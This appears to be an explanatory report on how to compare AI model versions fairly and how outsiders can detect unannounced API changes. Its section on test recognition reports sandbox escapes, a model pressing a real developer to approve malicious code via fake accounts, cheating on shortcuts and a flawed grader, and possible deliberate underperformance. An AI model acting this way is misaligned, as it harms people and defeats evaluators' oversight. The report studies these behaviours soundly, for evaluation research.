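In ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, a model explores a small game-like environment without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. It may take many actions, so the result depends on what it can remember from earlier ones. What it can remember depends on the harness, the software that presents the task, stores the history and passes on the model's actions.

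ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives percentage scores for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, uses features of OpenAI's API to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
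| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The adapter adds 36 points at the highest effort and 60 at medium. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again from its notes. Claude Code similarly became forgetful when a bug deleted its reasoning. The effect of effort also depends on the harness, since effort changes the score a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter.

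OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted on thezvi's blog in November 2026. It therefore gained 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness and 0.1 points with an adapter. Someone who mistakenly compared the old standard score with the new adapted score would find a gain of 37.3 points, and someone who compared the old adapted score with the new standard score would find a loss of 29.6 points.

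The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol with two API settings that retain its reasoning and condense its history, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that are open to every API customer, but not software built for this benchmark. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this was tolerable if they report the settings and the cost.

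Chollet's compromise suits customers better than people who study versions. Customers want to know what a model can do with everything the provider offers. But if the provider adds an API feature between two releases, scores from an adapted harness combine improvements in the model with improvements in the API. The standard harness separates the two, although it may understate what both versions can do, and by different amounts.

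Safeguards also affect scores. In early testing in Anthropic's own apps, they blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Blocked tasks had lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by about five points. If blocks on that benchmark fell by the same proportion, Fable 5.2 could score about three points higher without being any better at the tasks.

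### When the judge is updated

Language models that grade benchmark answers also get new versions. Yu and colleagues tested what happens when a new version replaces the old one as judge and the prompt stays the same. The judges graded text passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to search queries. The researchers compared these grades with human grades from two public test collections, from 2019 and 2020.

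The researchers used two prompts. UMBRELA explains the criteria and asks for a grade directly. EXAM has the judge rate how well the passage answers each of several questions about the query, and derives the grade from those ratings. The researchers kept the same questions for every version in a family, so only the judging could change. The table shows the percentage of the judge's grades that exactly matched the human grades in the 2019 collection.

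| Judge | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 45.8 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.1 | 56.4 |

With UMBRELA, agreement with human grades fell by 20 percentage points from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but with EXAM it rose by six. Qwen's results are more erratic. EXAM agreement dropped from 47.9% to 15.2% with Qwen 3 and then rose to 56.4% with Qwen 3.5, while UMBRELA agreement fell both times. Qwen 3 must have been making some systematic error with EXAM, because 15.2% is below the 25% agreement expected from picking one of the four grades at random.

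A judge model can match human grades less often without becoming worse at assessing passages. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, exact agreement between UMBRELA grades and human grades fell by 15 points, but the correlation between them rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.55. This could happen if the new version ranks the passages about as well but grades more strictly or more leniently throughout. In that case, the change would matter little to someone who only wants to know which of two passages is better.

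Agreement with human grades can also rise while correlation with them falls. With EXAM on the 2020 passages, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the human grade more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.8% against 52.9%), but the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This can happen when a judge gives the most common grade more often.

The researchers checked for noise by running each of the five Gemini Flash versions three times on the 2019 passages. The standard deviation of exact agreement was less than 0.1 percentage points, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes of several points in that family. They did not repeat the GPT runs, and they assumed that open models run on their own machines give identical answers at temperature 0. Noise is very unlikely to have caused a 20-point fall, but the check doesn't show how many individual grades change by chance.

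GPT-5 Mini probably lost more of GPT-4o Mini's correct UMBRELA grades than the 28.0% that Yu and colleagues report across both collections. Exact agreement fell by at least 20 points, from between 56% and 60% of all grades, so GPT-5 Mini must have lost more than a third of the correct ones. The 28.0% makes sense as a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the correct ones. Their Llama figures also fit this reading.

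If a benchmark changes its judge between two versions of a model, the new judge can hide an improvement. Suppose that the old judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A version that gets 70% of the questions right then scores

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

The new judge also accepts 90% of right answers, but only 10% of wrong ones. The next version gets 75% right and scores

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

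The better model appears to be two points worse. If the tester kept the old version's answers, the new judge can grade them too, which gives the old version 66% and puts the better model ahead again. Artificial Analysis made such a change when it stopped using GPT-4o to grade Humanity's Last Exam.

### When the model recognises the test

Two versions can also react differently to the test itself. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

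However, Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, also mentioned a suspected test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, so part of the fall may disappear in ordinary use.

Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words. In an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then decided whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. The table shows them beside the sandbox results, both in per cent.

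| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 | 35 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 36 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 | 43 |

Opus 5.5 left the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, though the two models were about equally aware of being tested. So a model can score well on this test without being unusually aware that it is being tested, although the two columns come from different sets of tasks.

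Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much awareness could explain. If a model recognises a share q of the scenarios, its overall rate is

rate = q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never breaks out when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so as often as Mythos 5, in 39% of cases. It would then have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests to reach an overall rate of 3.1%. If it recognised 43% of them, which is Anthropic's figure, its rate in the remaining scenarios would be 3.1 / 0.57 = 5.4%, still a very large improvement.

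AISI's figure for awareness is much higher. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by the institute's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), describes how properties that make AI models easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is above the 92% needed to explain the whole fall. But a model that considers this may conclude that it isn't being evaluated, or behave the same way regardless, so the 96% doesn't measure how often awareness changed the model's behaviour.

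Neither figure comes from the sandbox scenarios, and Anthropic's may be too low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

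*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside experiment, tried to measure how models' behaviour changes when they are told they are in a benchmark. It put models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Some prompts began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

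So recognising a test often changes little, and peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model to cheat less when told it is being tested. The extra line also doubled the gap between the versions, from 23 points to 46. Fable 5.2 did better even without the line, which suggests a real improvement, unless it recognised the test by itself. The evidence is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work and one rather obvious trap. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task with a flawed grader that was not built as a trap.

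Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking people it believes are simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

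That advice makes the 39% for Mythos 5 hard to dismiss, but the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 calls for more caution, since good behaviour in a test the model recognises may not carry over to ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the July scenario because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The fall in the sandbox test probably reflects some real improvement, but it does not show that Mythos 5.2 is twelve times less likely to break out in real work.

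Ability scores may be affected too. Anthropic's Risk Report warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice. If a new version scores lower on such a test, the tester has to consider whether it did so deliberately.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The safest way to compare two versions is to run both in the same week, under their exact snapshot names, and several times per question. Other conditions are harder to keep constant, but there is usually a second-best option.

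| Hold fixed | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|
| The questions | Run at least one version on both the old and the new set |
| Harness, prompt, tools and reasoning effort | Report each version in both setups |
| Access to answers | Block the internet, and add questions written after both training cut-offs |
| Safeguards | Count blocked tasks separately from wrong answers |
| The judge | Grade both versions' stored answers with the new judge |
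| Signs that this is a test | Run each version with and without an explicit hint |

Giving both versions the same prompt does not control for a hint that they are being tested, because one version may recognise the test when the other does not. A tester therefore has to measure how each version reacts to the hint. All of this requires access to the old version, except regrading its answers with a new judge. If the tester has saved every answer, that can be done even after the provider has shut the model down.

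## Can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

Outsiders can often detect that the model behind an API has changed, and for some models hourly checks cost less than a dollar a year. Finding out what changed, or whether it matters to users, is much harder. The tests flag a change in the same way whether a provider has swapped the model or moved it to new hardware, and most providers that researchers have asked did not explain.

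### Two sets of answers

To look for a change, a tester sends the same prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) at two different times. Let P stand for the probabilities that the earlier version gives to all possible answers, and Q for those of the later version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

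no change: P = Q

change: P ≠ Q

The tester sees only a sample of answers from each version, and two samples from the same model also differ by chance. A test therefore needs a measure of how different the samples are, and an estimate of how large that measure gets when nothing has changed. The usual rule is to reject "no change" if an unchanged model would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time.

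A 5% false-positive rate is too high for continuous monitoring. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so it would raise about 438 false alarms on an endpoint that never changed.

For an open model, the tester can run the published weights to get a sample from P. For a closed model, the tester must have collected answers before the change. If the provider doesn't announce its changes, the tester has to collect answers continually.

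### Why identical requests can return different probabilities

Sampling at a temperature above 0 makes a model's text vary, but the probabilities it samples from vary too. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

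The same request to a language model can get slightly different probabilities at different times of day because the number of other customers using the server affects the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the software divides the work differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of additions. A common explanation is that a graphics chip does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, but according to the post, this does not explain the variation in language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time.

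Small differences can lead to different answers. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

All 1,000 answers were identical when the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and an improved version of the same-order software took 42. The slower speed gives providers a reason not to use it, so a tester can't detect a model change simply by checking whether today's answer matches yesterday's.

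### What the four methods compare

| Method | What the tester sends | What the tester compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark | The same test questions | Accuracy on each question | Changes that leave the answers equally correct |
| Model equality testing | About 25 prompts, ten times each | The tokens at each position in the answers | Small changes, and new combinations of the same tokens |
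| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | The probabilities of the likeliest first tokens | Changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Border inputs | Five prompts on which the top tokens are almost tied | Which first tokens appear | Changes that appear only later in an answer |

Repeating a benchmark is the most familiar method, and the 2023 study of GPT-4 used it to compare two snapshots. Chauvin and colleagues tested a cheap version with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU. They measured the average change in accuracy per question:

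S = (1/100) × Σ |accuracy_new − accuracy_old|

The formula ignores the sign of each change, so gains and losses can't cancel out as they do in an average score. But even a short benchmark is expensive to repeat. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Benchmarks also measure a small part of a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that outside auditors typically use short answers and always take the most likely token. Such tests, like Cacioli's single runs at temperature 0, miss changes that leave the most likely token the same. A customer who samples answers at temperature 1 could still notice those changes.

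Model equality testing compares whole answers. Its similarity measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and from this it computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose the old version answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the new version answers "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new answers with probability 0.52, and one old and one new answer with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the two versions were the same, it would be 0.

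This measure can miss changes in which tokens appear together. Suppose the old version answers "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" equally often, and the new one answers "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often. Each token is as common at each position as before, so the distance is still 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish all distributions, but they found it needed fewer samples than the alternatives. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for reduced precision and for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. It also usually detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

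They then compared 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies with the Llama weights published by Meta. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's versions, including all four Perplexity endpoints and three of Amazon's. One Perplexity endpoint for Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

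### Logprob tracking step by step

Some APIs return the logprobs of the most likely tokens along with the text. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0 means certainty and −0.7 means about 50%. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They repeat this several times because the logprobs vary between identical requests.

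For each candidate token i, they average its logprob over the old replies and over the new ones. If a token is missing from the list in one reply, they give it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages, where n is the number of tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i(new) − a_i(old)|

Suppose that three tokens appear in the lists:

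| Token | Old average | New average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.40 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| "I" | −1.50 | −1.38 | 0.12 |
| "Hello" | −2.60 | −2.72 | 0.12 |

Here S is (0.06 + 0.12 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.10. To learn whether 0.10 is unusually large, the tester runs a permutation test. With ten old and ten new replies, the tester mixes all 20, deals them at random into two groups of ten and calculates S again. After many shuffles,

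p = (number of shuffles in which S is at least 0.10) / (number of shuffles)

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the original S should be similar to the values obtained after shuffling the labels. If only four of 1,000 shuffles reach the original value of 0.10, p is 0.004 and the tester would normally conclude that the endpoint has changed.

The method is cheap because one reply with logprobs contains much more information than one reply with only text. In the example, the probability of "It" fell from 67% to 63%. To detect that by counting how often "It" appears, a tester would need about

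2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × (1.96 / 0.04)² ≈ 1,100

replies from each version. With logprobs, ten may be enough.

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some copies on between one and 512 conversations, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They then measured how well each method distinguished the altered copies from the original. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that its statistic is larger when an altered copy is compared with the original than when the original is compared with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5.

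| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

The costs assume $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They also assume one reply per prompt each hour, so a test with ten old and ten new replies covers 20 hours. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in overall AUC is less certain than the difference in cost. But logprob tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while detection with the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16, and with model equality testing, half.

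Model equality testing scored low partly because many of the changes chosen were tiny. Gao and colleagues had designed the test for larger changes, such as a switch to a different model.

Logprob tracking has some gaps. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 164 returned logprobs. A provider could also change the length of answers without affecting the first token, or recognise the "x" requests and keep sending them to the old version. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes the test more expensive there, although it still allowed single-token requests through its own API.

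### Endpoints without logprobs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a test that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If two tokens are in contention and their z values (the numbers from which the software computes probabilities) differ by d, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is

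1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update puts one token's logit 0.01 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the small fluctuations between requests make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get different replies. The researchers found at least one on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They then collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference and compare them with three new replies at each later check, using

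distance = ½ × Σ |share of token in old replies − share in new replies|

If two tokens used to appear equally often and only one remains, the distance is 0.5. But when two tokens are equally likely, three replies to the same prompt will all match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so one prompt isn't enough. All five prompts would each give three matching replies by chance only (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.1% of the time.

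In a benchmark with nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. A version of model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Logprob tracking did slightly better than both. These AUCs come from a different set of models and changes, so they can't be added directly to the table above.

The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. A tester may also have to find new border inputs after each change, since a prompt that produces a tie in one version usually doesn't in another.

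### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending "x" to each endpoint every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 replies with the next and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The years in the table are the total observation time across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Years observed |
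|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Open models also seem to have changed more often. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models, the closed ones had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of observation, about one every four years, while the open ones had about one a year. A company that hosts an open model can change the precision, the software or the model itself, so a benchmark result for "Llama 3" from such a company may not hold a few months later.

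OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, we would expect about six in 6.9 years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been more stable than average. One of the changes on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, affected GPT-4o, so the same model name can be less stable at another provider.

"No changes" here means no large changes. Because the researchers had no confirmed examples to check against, they set a strict threshold and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less likely. This threshold made the field study much less sensitive than the laboratory test, so it could easily have missed a small update to an OpenAI model. Anthropic and Google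 were not among the ten providers.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 alarms were real, how many changes the threshold missed, or what caused any of them.

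### What an alarm can mean

A few later alarms do have a known or likely cause. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints with border inputs for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors endpoints by sending 800 short requests every few hours and comparing the replies with earlier ones. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model's weights may well have been the same before and after the switch.

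An outsider could not have distinguished the two cases from the alarm alone. In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues detected a new model version, different serving software and reduced precision, each on the next check. They needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Some endpoints vary so much that it hardly makes sense to look for a single change. When they tracked one Kimi K2 model across several providers in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the company that made the model, raised none.

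The problem is more serious for customers who buy access through a relay, a company that resells other companies' models and can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and compares its preferences with those of the official endpoint. Each audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models, but for some models a minor change in configuration also triggered an alarm, so it could wrongly flag an honest relay that adds a system prompt.

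Passing a test doesn't prove that a provider is honest either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers and warns that a pass covers only the answers in the sample. A reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Sampling can miss accidental faults too. When Anthropic's misrouting began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A tester who sent one request an hour for a day would have had an 82% chance (0.992²⁴) of missing the fault.

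### Does the change matter?

A detected change can be harmless. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance from the original model and the difference in accuracy on HumanEval, with distance explaining about 39% of the variation. Two endpoints can be far apart and equally inaccurate, for example if one writes incorrect code and the other writes nonsense.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether answers got worse by having another language model rate them from 1 to 7. Reducing the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B from 16 bits to 4 changed ratings by no more than 0.3 points. Model equality testing can detect the same 4-bit format in other models, so it would probably flag this change even though quality did not noticeably fall. At 3 bits, ratings fell by 0.5 points for English prose and 1.1 points for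 multi-step mathematics, so a customer who uses the model for mathematics would have more reason to worry than one who uses it for letters.

In his October 2026 study of changes in behaviour, Kaplan applies the same approach to questions such as whether a model takes more resources than it needs. He first compares each version with itself by having it answer every question twice. Nothing has changed between the two samples, so the true difference is zero. In 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. A method that found differences in ten of the 40 would be unreliable, whatever it found when applied to real updates.

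The next step is to measure changes of known size. The copies of two open models that Kaplan trained on medical advice serve this purpose, because he knew how much of the advice in each was harmful. The comparison was with a copy trained only on correct answers, because any retraining can change behaviour. From the standard error he calculates the smallest change that the method would detect 80% of the time:

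minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

With a standard error of 1.1 points, this comes to about 3 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A better judge model would hardly help, since most of the noise comes from the tested models' own randomness.

If the test finds no change, the tester reports how large a change could still have gone undetected. This bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the bound is ±3, so any change is probably no larger than 3 points. Without such a bound, "we found no change" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

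### A change that reasoning can hide

Kaplan's method gave a misleading result when the model reasoned before answering. The table compares the retrained copies of Qwen3.5-9B with the copy trained on correct advice. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, in the share of replies that declined unnecessary resources or influence.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
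|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers passed, and the bound on any change was ±3 points. The same weights did 30 points worse with reasoning off. The bound was correct, but only for the setting Kaplan had tested.

Even very little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, the gap was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before it finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the gap was 15 points, compared with 23 points without reasoning in the same run. The dots may have narrowed the gap a little, but the content of the reasoning clearly mattered more.

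The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. It reasoned in favour of self-interest and then gave an acceptable answer in less than 2% of replies. A more likely explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Kaplan did not test either explanation by training on examples that include reasoning.

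The evidence comes from two small models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, and only one of them can reason. Kaplan made all the changes himself and did not test closed models or provider updates. A commercial update changes many things at once and usually includes training with reasoning, so it may not leave such a large gap between results with reasoning on and reasoning off. But testing for this gap is inexpensive on models that let customers switch reasoning off, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

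An unannounced change is harder to date than to measure. Under an alias, the new version immediately replaces the old one, so a tester who wants to run Kaplan's comparison afterwards needs two sets of answers saved before the change, one with reasoning on and one with it off. The tester can then send "x" or a few border inputs every hour to learn when to ask the questions again. Hourly checks could also have dated the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found under a GPT-5 alias, which they could place only between mid-August and early October.

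## What do providers disclose about changes between versions, and why not more?

Providers usually announce a new version and list what it does better. Some also report what it does worse, but they rarely explain how they changed the training, and they have given their fullest explanations after failures. They withhold details partly because of competition and legal risk, and sometimes they don't know which change caused an effect. California and the European Union now require reports on some modified models, and New York will do so from January 2027. But these laws mainly address large-scale harm, so a provider can make a model worse at mathematics without having to tell the public.

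### What providers publish

A release note is usually a dated paragraph about what users will notice, while a system card contains test results. For some updates, OpenAI publishes an addendum to an earlier card. It published the GPT-5.1 addendum on 12 November 2025, the day of the release. In it, OpenAI listed the kinds of forbidden content on which the new models did slightly worse, and reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse on self-harm prompts that include images. OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 Instant was better at following instructions, but didn't say what it had changed in training. It relied on tests of near-final versions to assess dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so those results may not exactly match the released models.

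Outsiders can't check most of these scores. Willison found the addendum frustrating because OpenAI gave almost no detail about its Production Benchmarks beyond category names such as "extremism". He had missed an earlier addendum, dated 27 October, which defined two of the categories. That addendum covered the 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant, so OpenAI published its test results 24 days after users got the new version. The update had changed the model's behaviour far more than GPT-5.1 did, but it had no new name to draw attention to it.

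Providers disclose the most detail after something goes wrong. After withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI described its fine-tuning, reward signals and user trials. Anthropic explained three changes to Claude Code in similar detail, but only on 23 April 2026, 50 days after the first change. Anyone who had benchmarked the tool in March could then work out what had probably affected the results, but could no longer repeat the test under the same conditions.

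Some companies also publish behaviour specifications, which set out how they want their models to act. These are goals, so they don't show how a particular version behaves. OpenAI says its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Published system prompts are more concrete, since anyone can compare the text from two dates line by line. But they don't show changes to the weights. A published copy may also differ from what the model receives, because other code can alter the prompt, as it did with Grok in July 2025.

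### What the transparency index counts

The best comparison across companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and elsewhere. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Two team members scored each company separately on each question and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

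The 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less companies published, because only nine indicators stayed the same between the two years, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some disclosures did stop, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

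Two indicators directly cover changes between versions. One is for a versioning protocol, which explains how the company labels, updates and retires its models, and the other is for a change log. All 13 companies got the point for the change log.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores o3, includes a point for keeping a version-by-version record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements". Companies didn't have to report any regressions to earn it, and the sample answer they were given describes a 20-point gain on MATH and no losses. OpenAI earned the point with its release notes, the same series in which it had said in August 2024 that it couldn't specify how GPT-4o's answers had changed. A company can therefore get full marks on this indicator with change logs that leave out what a researcher would need.

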